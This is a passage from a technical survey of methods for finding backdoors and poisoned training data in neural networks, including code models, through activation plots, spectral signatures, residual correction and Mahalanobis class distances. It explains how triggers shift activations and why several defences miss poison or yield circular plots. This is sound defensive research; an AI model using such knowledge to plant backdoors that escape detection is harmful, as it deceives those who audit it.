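When only a small share of the training data is poisoned, a detector can use more than one direction. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tried between 1 and 50 leading directions on models that process computer code. The settings most researchers use were not the best in two-thirds of the attack scenarios. In one scenario with 5% poisoning, the backdoor still worked every time after the usual defence, but only 4.29% of the time with better settings. Low poisoning rates generally called for many directions, more than a two-axis plot can show, and high rates for few, as the variance calculation suggests.

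Another remedy is whitening with the variances of the clean data alone. In the example with 5% poison, this would reduce the leading clean direction's variance from 4 to 1 and leave the poison direction's at 2.71, so the first axis would follow the poison. Whitening with the variances of the whole class would give every direction the same variance, including the poison's. SPECTRE, a 2021 method by Hayase and colleagues, therefore estimates the covariance in a way that limits the influence of outliers, then whitens the data.

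Researchers still use both 2018 ideas. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) scores images by their spectral signatures to defend federated learning, in which many users train a shared model without pooling their data. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) applies activation clustering, reducing the activations with either PCA or t-SNE. The t-SNE version seems risky because k-means then clusters t-SNE's distorted layout.

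### Poison that shows in the plot

In *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, Granziol (2026) poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 and compared a PCA plot of the pixels with one of the penultimate layer. In the pixel plot, poisoned images from class 1 lay among the clean images of class 1. In the penultimate layer, they had moved towards the target, class 0, as had triggered images from every other class. The table gives distances from the clean mean of class 0 and the spread of each group (the length of its vector of standard deviations).

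| Original class | Distance, clean images | Distance, with trigger | Spread, clean images | Spread, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (target) | 0.0 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 5.9 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 5.2 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 5.9 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 6.2 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 5.6 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 5.2 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
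| 9 | 5.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

The trigger clearly has a large effect on the activations. It moves images from more than 5 units away to less than 2. That doesn't make the poison easy to find, though. The auditor has to separate it from the clean images of class 0, and their spread is 2.2, more than the distance to any of the poisoned means. Granziol reads the result in this way too. He attributes it to neural collapse and calls the poisoned images near-clones of the target class. (His paper also proves that an effective backdoor can escape spectral detection, but the proof concerns how sharply a simplified model's loss curves around an input, not PCA of activations.)

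*Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024) found a similar result using a different vector to describe each image. Poisoned images separated from the clean images of the class they came from but overlapped the target class "almost exactly". Chen and colleagues had seen the opposite in one of their digit experiments, where poisoned fours, fives and sixes stayed close to the clean fours, fives and sixes. Their network had four layers, whereas Granziol's had 110. A deeper network may do more to merge images that share a label, but neither study tests this.

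In Granziol's measurements, the triggered images are more tightly packed than the clean images of their original class, in most cases about half as spread out. A PCA plot of class 0 might therefore still show a dense spot inside a looser cloud, if its two axes happen to separate the poisoned images from the clean ones.

*SABRE-FL* (Khan, Chandio and Anwar, 2025) includes a plot with a much cleaner separation. The paper studies CLIP, a model that places images and captions in one shared space, in a federated setting where each user tunes only a small set of prompt vectors. Malicious users added imperceptible noise to their images. In the t-SNE plot, the embeddings of clean images are clearly apart from those of their poisoned counterparts.

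The attackers optimised the noise to move the embeddings, and this separation shows that it did. The separation does not come from a network learning two routes to one label, because CLIP's image encoder was frozen and never trained on the poison. The plot also pairs clean images with poisoned ones, so about half of its dots are poison, far more than an auditor could expect. The width of the gap means little because this is a t-SNE plot.

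Khan and colleagues provide better evidence with a detector trained on these embeddings. They trained it on one set of photographs and used it on five others to decide which users' updates to reject. The backdoor's success rate fell from 93.9% to 7.6% on photographs of aircraft and from 41.7% to 1.1% on flowers. The difference between clean and poisoned embeddings therefore carries over to new images. However, the detector had an advantage because the triggers in its training examples were made by the same method the attackers used. The defence also assumes a limit on how many users are malicious.

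### Poison that the plot misses

In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, or 10% of the target class, using an attack called BAAT that leaves the labels unchanged. The poisoned and clean images overlapped in a PCA plot of the activations, but PCA after a correction revealed the poisoned ones.

The correction requires a few images that are known to be clean, by default 30 per class. For each suspect activation $x_i$, the method looks for the mixture of clean activations $r_1, \dots, r_{30}$ from the same class that comes closest to it:

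$$\min_{\alpha}\ \Big\| x_i - \sum_{j} \alpha_j r_j \Big\|^2 + \lambda \|\alpha\|^2, \qquad \alpha_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j \alpha_j = 1 .$$

The second term, whose strength $\lambda$ the user sets, discourages mixtures that rely on only a few references. Subtracting the mixture from $x_i$ leaves a residual, the part of the activation that clean images can't account for. In a PCA plot of the residuals, the poisoned images were more clearly separated from the clean ones. The variance calculation suggests why. Subtraction removes much of the ordinary variation but should leave most of the shift. In the earlier example, cutting the leading clean variance from 4 to 2 would be enough to put 5% poison on the first axis. (SCR compares each point only with its own class, unlike the class-distance transform, which uses every class.)

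The detector itself doesn't use the plot. It estimates a common shift in each class's residuals, keeps only classes where the shift is unusually large compared with other classes, and flags images that lie far along it. Averaged over nine to twelve attacks per dataset, it gave these results:

| Dataset | Poison caught | Clean images flagged | Poison caught by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.71% | 1.96% | 85.95% |
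| CIFAR-100 | 99.87% | 0.43% | 65.58% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 99.81% | 0.23% | 66.13% |

SPECTRE did worse even though Yang, Huang and colleagues gave it the target class and the number of poisoned images. However, they were testing their own method, SCR, and the percentages understate the harm from its false alarms. In the BAAT example, SCR caught all 500 poisoned images and flagged 2.44% of the clean ones. If that is a share of all 49,500 clean images, SCR flagged about 1,200 of them. Only the attacked class passed the screening, so these would all belong to that class and make up more than a quarter of its clean images.

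Detection depends heavily on the choice of comparison. When Yang, Huang and colleagues subtracted the mean of the clean references instead of a tailored mixture, the share of poison caught on Tiny ImageNet fell to 44%. When they subtracted the single nearest reference, it fell to zero. Ranking images by the length of the residual instead of its direction caught only 25%. Poisoned images are thus detectable because many of them deviate in the same direction, even though each one may not be far from everything else.

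Some attacks leave no visible separation in the activations, so a class that forms a single cloud in a plot may still contain poisoned examples.

### What an auditor sees

Nearly all of these plots show the poisoned examples in their own colour. The researchers can do this because they added the poison themselves. An auditor doesn't know which examples are poisoned, so sees them in the same colour as the rest of the target class.

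The colours make the groups look more distinct. Suppose two equally large groups, each following a bell curve, lie two standard deviations apart along an axis. In two colours, one group is plainly on the left and the other on the right, but in a single colour they form one cloud that is densest in the middle. A group that makes up 10% of the class has to be about 3.3 standard deviations from the rest before the density dips between them. Showing each plot first in a single colour would let readers judge the separation without this effect, and it would take almost no extra work.

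Researchers also know which class to plot, and they choose how much poison to include. Khan and colleagues' plot has equal numbers of poisoned and clean images. *DeepView* (2019), which tests a projection that uses the classifier, has a more realistic share, with 20 backdoored images among 600. An auditor of a 100-class dataset would have to look through 100 plots for each layer, most or all of them showing clean classes, and some of those classes would probably look suspicious by chance. Automated methods also flag clean images. In two of Tamang's five runs on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, clustering flagged 1,731 and 1,499 images. Without its screening of classes, SCR flagged between 47% and 63% of all clean images.

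Even a genuine split may have nothing to do with poisoning, like the one between light and dark house numbers in Rauber and colleagues' plots, so the auditor has to look at the inputs. Chen and colleagues recommend this, and suggest averaging the images in each cluster or listing its most typical words. In their film-review data, the smaller cluster held 479 texts labelled negative, but one of them called its film the best indie of the year, and the cluster's typical words included "good", "fun" and a shortened form of "travelerthehorse".

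This check works if a person can recognise either the trigger or the wrong label. Nobody could see the noise in Khan and colleagues' images, but the labels were wrong. BAAT leaves the labels correct and uses an attribute of the image's content as its trigger, so an auditor who found the poisoned cluster might still see nothing odd in it.

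## What changes when each point is described by its distance to every class?

Poisoned images can differ from clean ones along directions in which clean activations hardly vary, and a PCA plot leaves those directions out. The class-distance transform is one way to bring them back. It fits a distribution to each class's activations, measures how far a point lies from each distribution in units of that distribution's spread, and replaces the point's activation with the list of distances. With ten classes, a 512-dimensional activation becomes ten numbers, which PCA, t-SNE or UMAP then projects.

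No published study appears to compare these distance plots with ordinary PCA and t-SNE plots on clean and poisoned networks. The arguments for using distance plots come from the mathematics, from detectors that use similar distances without plotting them, and from a doctoral thesis that plots distances to cluster centres for other purposes.

### The procedure

Start with images that somebody has checked, and record their activations. For each class $c$, compute the mean $\mu_c$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$ of its activations. The Mahalanobis distance from an activation $x$ to the class is

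$$d_c(x) = \sqrt{(x - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma_c^{-1} (x - \mu_c)} .$$

As in Kamoi and Kobayashi's test, the squared distance is a sum with one term for each principal component, but here the components are the class's own. Each term is the square of the point's distance from the class mean along that component, measured in standard deviations. *Interpreting Neural Networks through Mahalanobis Distance* (2024) points out that a single neuron can compute the distance along one component, before it is squared, given the right weights and an absolute-value activation function. The transform is therefore much like an extra network layer whose weights come from class statistics instead of training.

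Repeating this for all $K$ classes gives the vector $(d_1, \dots, d_K)$, and the last step projects these vectors to two dimensions.

The idea of fitting a bell curve to each class's activations and measuring Mahalanobis distances to it is best known from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They wanted a detector, not a plot. They computed a separate mean for each class but a single covariance matrix shared by all of them,

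$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N} \sum_c \sum_{i:\, y_i = c} (x_i - \mu_c)(x_i - \mu_c)^\top ,$$

where $y_i$ is the label of image $i$ and $N$ the number of images. They scored each input by its squared distance to the nearest class and ignored its distances to the others.

The distances preserved class information. For a 34-layer ResNet, assigning each test image to its nearest class was as accurate as using the network's output. The distances also helped to detect foreign inputs. With a network trained on CIFAR-10 and house numbers as the foreign images, the AUROC was 93.92, against 89.88 for the network's confidence. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the ordinary images, the distances detected 54.5% of the house numbers. Lee and colleagues raised this to 96.4% by altering each input slightly to look more typical before measuring it, and by combining distances from several layers. A plot of one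 layer's unmodified distances includes neither change. Lee and colleagues also found that earlier layers often detected foreign inputs better than the final features did, so the penultimate layer isn't always the best one to plot.

### What the distances keep and what they lose

Suppose all classes share one covariance matrix. The squared distances to classes $a$ and $b$ both contain the term $x^\top \Sigma^{-1} x$, which cancels when we subtract:

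$$d_a(x)^2 - d_b(x)^2 = 2(\mu_b - \mu_a)^\top \Sigma^{-1} x + \mu_a^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu_a - \mu_b^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu_b .$$

The right-hand side is linear in $x$, meaning it is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers plus a constant. The same weighted sums appear in linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a classical method for finding directions in which the class means differ most relative to the spread within classes. We could therefore have used LDA to find where a point lies *between* the classes, without any distances.

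The distances add a measure of how atypical the point is. Rescale the space so that the shared covariance is 1 in every direction, which turns Mahalanobis distance into ordinary distance. The $K$ class means now lie on a flat surface of at most $K-1$ dimensions. Any point has a shadow on that surface and a height $h$ above it, and by Pythagoras

$$d_c(x)^2 = (\text{distance from the shadow to the mean of class } c)^2 + h^2 .$$

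The height is the same for every class. Ten squared distances thus contain nine LDA coordinates, which locate the shadow, plus $h$. If the layer has 512 dimensions, the other 503 directions affect nothing but $h$. (With a separate covariance for each class, the terms no longer cancel and the boundaries between classes curve, but each distance still combines departures in all directions into one number.)

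Two backdoors that push images off the surface by the same amount in opposite directions get identical distances, because height measures only how far an image is from the surface. Losing the direction is serious, since SCR's success depended on which direction the poisoned images deviated in, not how far.

Summing over so many directions also makes a shift in any one of them harder to detect. Venkataramanan, Benbihi and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Latent Representations for Uncertainty Estimation using Mahalanobis Distance in Deep Classifiers*, use the fact that squared distances to a Gaussian class follow a chi-squared distribution. In 512 dimensions, this distribution has a mean of 512 and a standard deviation of 32. A trigger that shifts activations by 10 standard deviations in one direction adds 100 to the squared distance, which is about three standard deviations of the squared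 distances for clean inputs. A shift of 6 adds 36, just over one standard deviation. An auditor who knew the direction could easily see both shifts by measuring along it.

The transform also does not make ten classes fit on two axes. In a collapsed network, each image is close to its own class and equally far from the rest, so its vector has one small entry and $K-1$ large, equal ones. The vectors for the different classes again spread evenly over $K-1$ directions, so two principal components keep the same $2/(K-1)$ of the variance between classes, or 22% for ten classes.

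An auditor may do better to skip the projection and plot two of the distances directly, such as the distance to the labelled class against the distance to the nearest other class. *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour* (2021) uses a linear version of this approach, in which each axis is a direction especially representative of one class. A heatmap with a row for each image and a column for each class can show all ten distances. In their work on merged labels, Yang and colleagues used heatmaps to show the average distances between classes at four points in training.

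### A poisoned class in three dimensions

Suppose two classes of equal size have means at −5 and +5 on the first axis, with a standard deviation of 1 around each mean. Both classes have a standard deviation of 3 on the second axis and 0.1 on the third. The attacker's images have the second class's label and look ordinary on the first two axes, but they are all at 1.0 on the third, where clean images have a mean of 0.

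The first axis has a variance of 26 (25 from the gap between the classes and 1 from the spread within them), the second has 9, and the third has about 0.06 even if a tenth of the second class is poisoned. A plot of the first two components therefore captures about 99.8% of the variance, but it shows the poisoned points among the clean points of the second class.

The third axis counts for much more in Mahalanobis distance. A poisoned point that is average on the first two axes lies $1.0/0.1 = 10$ from the second class. The table gives typical distances for points with ordinary scatter on those axes when both fits use clean data.

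| Points | Distance to first class | Distance to second class |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, first class | 1.7 | 10.1 |
| Clean, second class | 10.1 | 1.7 |
| Poisoned, labelled second class | 14.2 | 10.1 |

A scatter plot of these two columns shows three groups, with the poisoned points far from both classes. The improvement comes from accounting for covariance. In Euclidean distance, clean points typically lie 3.2 from the mean of the second class and poisoned points 3.3.

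t-SNE would probably separate these particular points too, since in three dimensions most of them have neighbours much closer than 1.0. A few hundred directions of ordinary noise would remove that advantage. They would also dilute the Mahalanobis distances, but less severely, because a shift of 10 standard deviations still adds 100 to the square.

### When the fit includes the poison

An auditor who has no clean data has to fit each class on the suspect data itself. If 10% of the points used to fit the second class are poisoned, its mean on the third axis moves from 0 to 0.1 and its variance rises from 0.01 to

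$$0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.9 \times 1.0^2 = 0.099 .$$

The poison's distance falls from 10 to $0.9/\sqrt{0.099}$, or about 2.9. Roughly one clean point in 50 is that far out anyway.

A stronger trigger would not make the poison much easier to find. If a fraction $e$ of the class sits at a distance $s$ from the rest, and the clean points have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in that direction, the poison's distance in the fitted units is

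$$\frac{(1-e)\,s}{\sqrt{(1-e)\,\sigma^2 + e(1-e)\,s^2}} \;<\; \sqrt{\frac{1-e}{e}} .$$

As $s$ grows, the poison increases the fitted spread about as fast as it moves away, so its distance never exceeds the limit on the right.

| Share of the fitted class that is poisoned | Largest possible distance along the shift |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 |
| 5% | 4.4 |
| 10% | 3.0 |
| 20% | 2.0 |
| 50% | 1.0 |

At 50% poisoning, clean and poisoned points are equally far from the fitted mean, and Tamang's spectral detector failed for the same reason. Lee and colleagues report that their method still works well when some training labels are random. That result may not extend to backdoors, because a backdoor moves all its images in the same direction, while random errors scatter over many classes and directions.

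The natural remedy is a covariance estimate that resists outliers, such as the one in SPECTRE. But Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, concluded that a popular estimator of this kind, the Minimum Covariance Determinant, isn't suitable for high-dimensional data. In their tests on simulated data without outliers, new points from the same distribution appeared farther from the fitted class as the number of dimensions grew, and the effect was larger with the robust estimator than with the ordinary one. This happened even with more than five times as many points as dimensions, a ratio that is supposed to be safe.

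### Distances that work with the poison included

In *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini stopped most attacks even though they included the poisoned examples when they computed the class centres. The attacks they studied leave labels correct and use no trigger. For example, an attacker alters some pictures of ships very slightly so that a network trained on them classifies one particular frog as a ship.

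They described each image by the mean and variance of every channel at the network's batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations at various depths. The centre of a class is the same statistics computed over all the training images with its label, and an image's distance to it is a weighted sum of cosine distances over the layers. In histograms of distance to the ship centre, 200 poisoned ships had minimal overlap with 200 clean ones. Most of the poisoned images that overlapped had no effect on a network trained on them.

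Their defence removes any image whose nearest class centre doesn't match its label. They tested it with a feature extractor trained on other CIFAR-10 images and a final classifier trained on 50 images per class, with a poison budget of 14% of that small dataset. The table gives the attacks' success rates, averaged over four architectures, with test accuracy in brackets. They counted only attacks that worked without a defence. Training on clean data gave 89.64% accuracy.

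| Attack | Nearest-neighbour defence | Spectral signatures | Distance to class centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 8.4% (89.5%) | 2.9% (85.1%) | 2.9% (89.6%) |
| Bullseye polytope | 66.1% (87.4%) | 55.4% (67.0%) | 4.2% (89.6%) |
| Gradient matching | 47.7% (87.4%) | 66.0% (64.6%) | 4.0% (89.6%) |

The nearest-neighbour method comes from *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019), which includes a plot whose horizontal axis is the line joining the centres of two classes. The results still held when De Gaspari and colleagues trained the feature extractor on CINIC-10, a related but different set of photographs. With a ResNet-18, the three attacks succeeded 0%, 4.4% and 2.2% of the time.

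The contaminated centres did little harm for two reasons. The method fits no covariance, so the poisoned images can't inflate the scale used to measure their distances. The frog centre also stays clean, because every poisoned image has a ship label. If a fraction $e$ of the "ships" sits at the frog centre, the ship centre moves only a fraction $e$ of the way towards them, and they remain closer to the frog centre. This is the best argument for recording the distance to *every* class, not just the labelled one.

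It doesn't carry over to the standard backdoor, in which the attacker changes the labels. Poisoned images then have the target's label and, in a collapsed network, the target's activations too, so the nearest centre is that of the labelled class. An image's typical distance from the target class's centre can be calculated from Granziol's measurements as the square root of the squared offset plus the squared spread. It is between 1.5 and 2.5 for triggered images from the nine other classes, and 2.2 for clean images of the target class. A plot of Euclidean distances would show the two groups together. Only a distance that accounts for the class's covariance could separate them, and only if the remaining offset lies in a direction in which the target class hardly varies.

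### Classes that are not bell-shaped

A mean and a covariance describe a class fully only if its activations follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution. Lee and colleagues give two reasons to expect this, but neither is strong. The first is that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to a classifier of exactly the form that a network's last layer has. The converse doesn't hold, because a linear output layer can separate classes of many shapes. The second is that a t-SNE plot of their test images showed all ten classes clearly separated. But t-SNE evens out densities, so the plot shows little about the distribution inside each class.

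Venkataramanan and colleagues observe that ordinary classifier training doesn't force the classes to be Gaussian. They cite work showing that a class usually consists of several clusters of similar-looking images, such as images taken from a similar angle. Rauber and colleagues' dark and light house numbers are an example. Suppose one class forms two clusters at −4 and +4 along some direction, each with a standard deviation of 1. The fitted mean is 0 and the fitted standard deviation is $\sqrt{17}$, about 4.1. Points at the centre of either cluster are then at distance 0.97 from the class, while a poisoned image in the middle of the empty gap between them is at distance 0 and counts as the most typical member of the class.

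Venkataramanan and colleagues deal with this by changing the training. Every ten passes through the data, they find the classes in which the network misclassifies more than 30% of validation images, split them into roughly Gaussian clusters, and treat each cluster as its own class. An auditor can't change how a finished network was trained, but could split its classes in the same way and measure the distance to each part. However, poisoned data often forms a cluster too. If the auditor fits the parts on suspect data, the poisoned examples get their own mean and covariance, and so look typical.

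One attack creates such a cluster deliberately. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2026), in *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, describe an attacker who takes images from a class that the classifier doesn't know and labels them all as one of the known classes. The network learns the new class as a subclass of the known one, so an access control system might treat a foe as a friend. A single Gaussian fitted to the poisoned class would stretch to cover both parts, and two Gaussians would fit both of them well. Only a fit on trusted images gives the newcomers a chance to stand out. (The defence that Yang, Miller and Kesidis propose needs no access to the training data.)

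### Covariances from too few points

A covariance matrix for 512 numbers has 131,328 separate entries, so estimating one takes a lot of data. With too little data, the points used for the fit look more typical of the class than new points from the same distribution. Maciejewski and colleagues measured this effect by fitting a Gaussian to one sample and testing it on another. With 2,000 dimensions and 5,000 points, roughly the numbers for one CIFAR-10 class in a ResNet-101, an input from outside the class had to be at a distance of more than 62 from the fitted class to look different from new points that belonged to it. With 20,000 points, the required distance fell to 50.

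These numbers make sense. The average squared distance of the fitted points equals the number of dimensions for any data, so those points lie about $\sqrt{2000} \approx 44.7$ from their class. For new points from the same distribution, the expected squared distance is larger by a factor of about $5000/(5000 - 2000)$, so they lie about 58 from the class.

The effect also appeared in a real network. Maciejewski and colleagues compared the distances of training and test images to their own class using Welch's $t$, the difference between the two averages divided by its standard error. For CIFAR-10, $t$ averaged 40.1 with a separate covariance for each class, 8.8 with a shared covariance and 8.9 with Euclidean distance. Sharing the covariance removed most of the gap. The remaining gap probably comes from the network, since it also appears with Euclidean distance, which uses no covariance, and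 networks cluster their training images more tightly than new ones.

But a shared covariance did not improve the detector. The table gives AUROC for two networks, each tested on two kinds of foreign image.

| Trained on | Foreign images | Euclidean | Standardised Euclidean | Shared covariance | Covariance per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 93.00 | 86.59 | 91.13 | 89.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.38 | 86.30 | 78.18 | 85.91 |
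| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 75.21 | 85.85 | 81.82 | 81.31 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 73.29 | 69.77 | 65.65 | 69.42 |

Plain Euclidean distance performed best in three of the four comparisons and worst in the other. Lee and colleagues had found that Mahalanobis distance worked better than Euclidean in a similar test with different foreign images. Maciejewski and colleagues conclude that no version is best in general, which seems fair on this evidence.

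*HOLE* (2025) examines activations by tracking how groups of points join up as the allowed distance grows. It offers Mahalanobis distance as one of five options, each of which brings out different structure. *HOLE* measures distances in the full space and uses PCA only to position the points in the plot. A class-distance plot is worth drawing with Euclidean distance as well, because a group that appears only in the Mahalanobis version depends on the estimated covariance. Such a group may be real, like the poison in the three-dimensional example, but it needs a separate check.

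### Circular plots

Ordinary PCA and t-SNE plots are laid out without using the labels. The class-distance transform lacks this safeguard, because the labels determine which points are used in each fit.

Minch (2023), in *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization*, encountered an extreme form of the problem. His method replaces each point with its Euclidean distances to a set of centres, found with k-means, before applying PCA, t-SNE or another projection. Some centres come from the whole dataset and others from within a single class, and a classifier decides which class's centres to use for each point. To test this, he generated random 100-dimensional data and used different sets of centres for different points. Both PCA and t-SNE showed separate clusters, although the data had no group structure, because each set of centres acted as its own coordinate system.

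Adding centres common to all points gave them a shared frame of reference. In an artificial dataset of five overlapping classes, combining common and class-specific centres kept the classes apart and preserved their arrangement. But that test used the true labels to choose the centres, which partly explains the separation. On handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, with 100 centres of each kind, a nearest-neighbour classifier did better in the new plots, although the plots preserved neighbourhoods slightly less well. Minch plotted images, not activations, and did not test poisoned data. He also considered supervised plots less desirable in general, partly because much data has no labels.

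The class-distance transform avoids the worst of this by measuring every point against the same $K$ classes, but it can still be circular. Take 300 activations of 512 numbers and give them all the same label. After subtracting the mean, 300 points span only 299 directions, so the covariance matrix has no inverse. The usual workaround is the pseudo-inverse, which gives the other 213 directions no weight. The Mahalanobis distance of each of the 300 points to its own class is then exactly

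$$d = \frac{n-1}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{299}{\sqrt{300}} \approx 17.26 ,$$

provided that no point is redundant, which is practically certain with real activations. The actual values of the activations make no difference.

This is the limit on poisoned points again. With more dimensions than points, each point can depart from the mean in a direction that none of the others share, so it acts like poison making up 1/300 of the class and reaches the maximum distance. (The limit for $e = 1/300$ is 17.29, and dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ in the covariance lowers it to 17.26.)

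Suppose we draw 600 points from a single spherical Gaussian and randomly label half of them A and half B. The labels are unrelated to the points' positions, yet each point's label can be recovered perfectly from its distances to the two classes.

| Points | Distance to class A | Distance to class B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled A, used in the fit | 17.26 exactly | about 20.6 |
| Labelled B, used in the fit | about 20.6 | 17.26 exactly |
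| Not used in either fit | about 20.6 | about 20.6 |

On a scatter plot of the two distances, the A points form a vertical line and the B points a horizontal one. A reader could spot the problem from these lines, but projecting many such distances again could blur the lines into convincing clumps.

More data reduces the effect, but even 5,000 points per class do not remove it in 512 dimensions. With random labels, points would lie about 22.6 from their own class and 23.9 from any other. The gap in squared distance is 59, more than one and a half times the scatter of squared distances for new points. If the classes share a covariance, this gap shrinks to about 0.2, because the labels can then affect only the means.

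### Held-out points, shrinkage and shuffled labels

The most direct solution is to plot only points that weren't used in the fit. When data is scarce, an auditor can divide it into five parts, fit the classes on four, measure the distances for the fifth, and repeat until every point has been measured against a fit that excluded it. The five fits differ slightly, which is a mild form of the problem Minch had with his random data, so the auditor can colour the dots by part to check that the parts don't form separate groups. Holding points out also doesn't remove contamination, because if a tenth of a class is poisoned, about a tenth of the points used in each fit of that class will be too.

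Shrinkage makes the covariance more stable by mixing it with a round one:

$$\Sigma_{\alpha} = (1 - \alpha)\,\Sigma + \alpha\,\tau I ,$$

where $\tau$ is the average variance over all directions and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. This makes the matrix invertible and keeps tiny variances from dominating the distance. At $\alpha = 1$ it becomes Euclidean distance up to a constant factor. The cost falls on exactly those directions that made the transform attractive. In the three-dimensional example, $\alpha = 0.01$ reduces the poison's distance along the third axis from 10 to 4.8, and $\alpha = 0.1$ reduces it to 1.7, not far above the typical total distance of a clean point, which is then about 1.4.

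Venkataramanan and colleagues run PCA first, which carries the same risk. They keep enough components to explain 95% of the variance. In the example, that cutoff would discard the third axis and, with it, the poison's deviation.

An auditor will likely need a compromise like this, because trusted data is usually scarce. SCR's default of 30 clean images per class gives 300 images for ten classes. After subtracting the class means, these span at most 290 of the 512 directions, so even a covariance matrix shared across classes cannot be inverted. A pseudo-inverse would give no weight to the remaining 222 directions, so a poisoned image's deviation along them would add nothing to its distance.

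To see how much of a plot is circular, one can permute the labels among the points used in the fit, repeat the entire procedure with the same settings, and colour the new plot by the shuffled labels. Any separation that remains comes from the method. It is better to do this at least 20 times and compare both the pictures and a number, such as the share of points whose nearest class matches their label. For held-out points with shuffled labels, this share should be about $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes.

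The control tests only the transform. It can't detect that a network has memorised its training labels, as in Yang and colleagues' experiment with randomly split classes, so the plot should still use images the network never trained on. Shuffling the class labels doesn't test for poison either. A useful test for poison compares the suspect images' distances to their labelled class with those of trusted images left out of the fit.

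## Do other projections that use labels or the classifier do better?

Projections that use the labels or the classifier usually show more clearly separated classes than PCA, t-SNE or UMAP, and some show things an ordinary plot leaves out, such as where the network's prediction changes. But they are worse evidence that the activations separate the classes, because the labels or predictions affect where the points are placed. De Bodt and colleagues point out that separating classes can conflict with preserving structure when the main structure in the data has little to do with the classes.

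The class-distance transform uses labels to build new coordinates before projecting. Other methods use labels or the classifier's output to change the distances between points, choose the axes, or decide which errors to allow in the layout.

### Distances that follow the classifier

In *DeepView*, Schulz, Hinder and Hammer measure how far apart two images are by how much the classifier's output changes on the way from one to the other. The classifier $f$ gives each image a list of class probabilities. They compare two such lists, $p$ and $q$, with the Jensen-Shannon distance:

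$$d_{JS}(p, q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, m)}, \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q).$$

Comparing only the two endpoints would put all images with the same prediction at distance zero, even if they came from separate regions of the input space. The method therefore mixes in ordinary distance $d_S$, with a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and adds up the changes along a path. In practice the path is a straight line from $x$ to $y$, cut into $n$ equal steps at the points $p_0, \dots, p_n$:

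$$d(x, y) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ (1-\lambda)\, d_{JS}\big(f(p_{i-1}), f(p_i)\big) + \lambda\, d_S(p_{i-1}, p_i) \Big].$$

Suppose the network classifies two images as ships with full confidence, but the straight line between them crosses a region that it classifies as cars with high confidence. The endpoints have identical predictions, so their Jensen-Shannon distance is 0. Along the line, the prediction changes from ship to car and back. If the distance is summed over fine steps, each complete change adds $\pi/\sqrt{8} \approx 1.11$, for a total of about 2.2 before weighting. If $\lambda = 0$ and the shortest path replaces the straight line, the summed distance is, up to a constant factor, the distance under the Fisher metric, a standard measure of how fast a probability distribution changes.

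UMAP then lays out the images using these distances. To fill in the background, the program places a fine grid over the plot and makes an image for each grid position by averaging reference images, giving more weight to those whose dots are nearby. It runs the network on these images and colours each position by the predicted class. The plot shows which inputs the network treats alike and roughly where the predicted class changes.

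Schulz and colleagues tested this on 300 CIFAR-10 test images. They guessed the network's prediction for each image from the five nearest dots and were right 96.3% of the time, compared with 18.3% in a UMAP plot based on Euclidean distances between the images. This is weak evidence of faithfulness, because the network's predictions were used both to compute the distances and to score the plot. They also used this score to choose $\lambda$, taking the largest value (0.65) that didn't noticeably lower it. The baseline was also easy to beat, since a UMAP plot of the penultimate layer would probably have done far better than one of the pixels.

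The background also needs caution, because its colour matched the network's answer for 99.5% of the images used to build the reverse mapping but only 83.3% of the others. The plot also can't show what the network does across most of the input space, because the grid is flat and its images form only a two-dimensional surface in a space of 3,072 pixel values.

### A backdoor found through its neighbours

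*DeepView* includes a test on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grey pictures of clothing. Schulz and colleagues planted a standard backdoor in a four-layer network, with a small pattern as the trigger. The network still classified 90% of clean test images correctly, so its accuracy on them didn't reveal the backdoor. Schulz and colleagues then plotted 600 test images, 20 of which carried the trigger.

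Unsurprisingly, the shoes formed one group, and T-shirts overlapped with shirts. But trousers, especially one subset of them, were next to bags, although the two have little in common. Schulz and colleagues zoomed in and used the reverse mapping to produce images at several positions. One part of the trousers region gave ordinary trousers, while another gave bags with a pattern in the top right corner, which the network classified as trousers.

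The mixed distance probably explains the odd location. Triggered bags have the pixels of bags but the predictions of trousers, so each part of the distance pulls them towards a different group. An ordinary plot of a late layer could easily hide them among the trousers.

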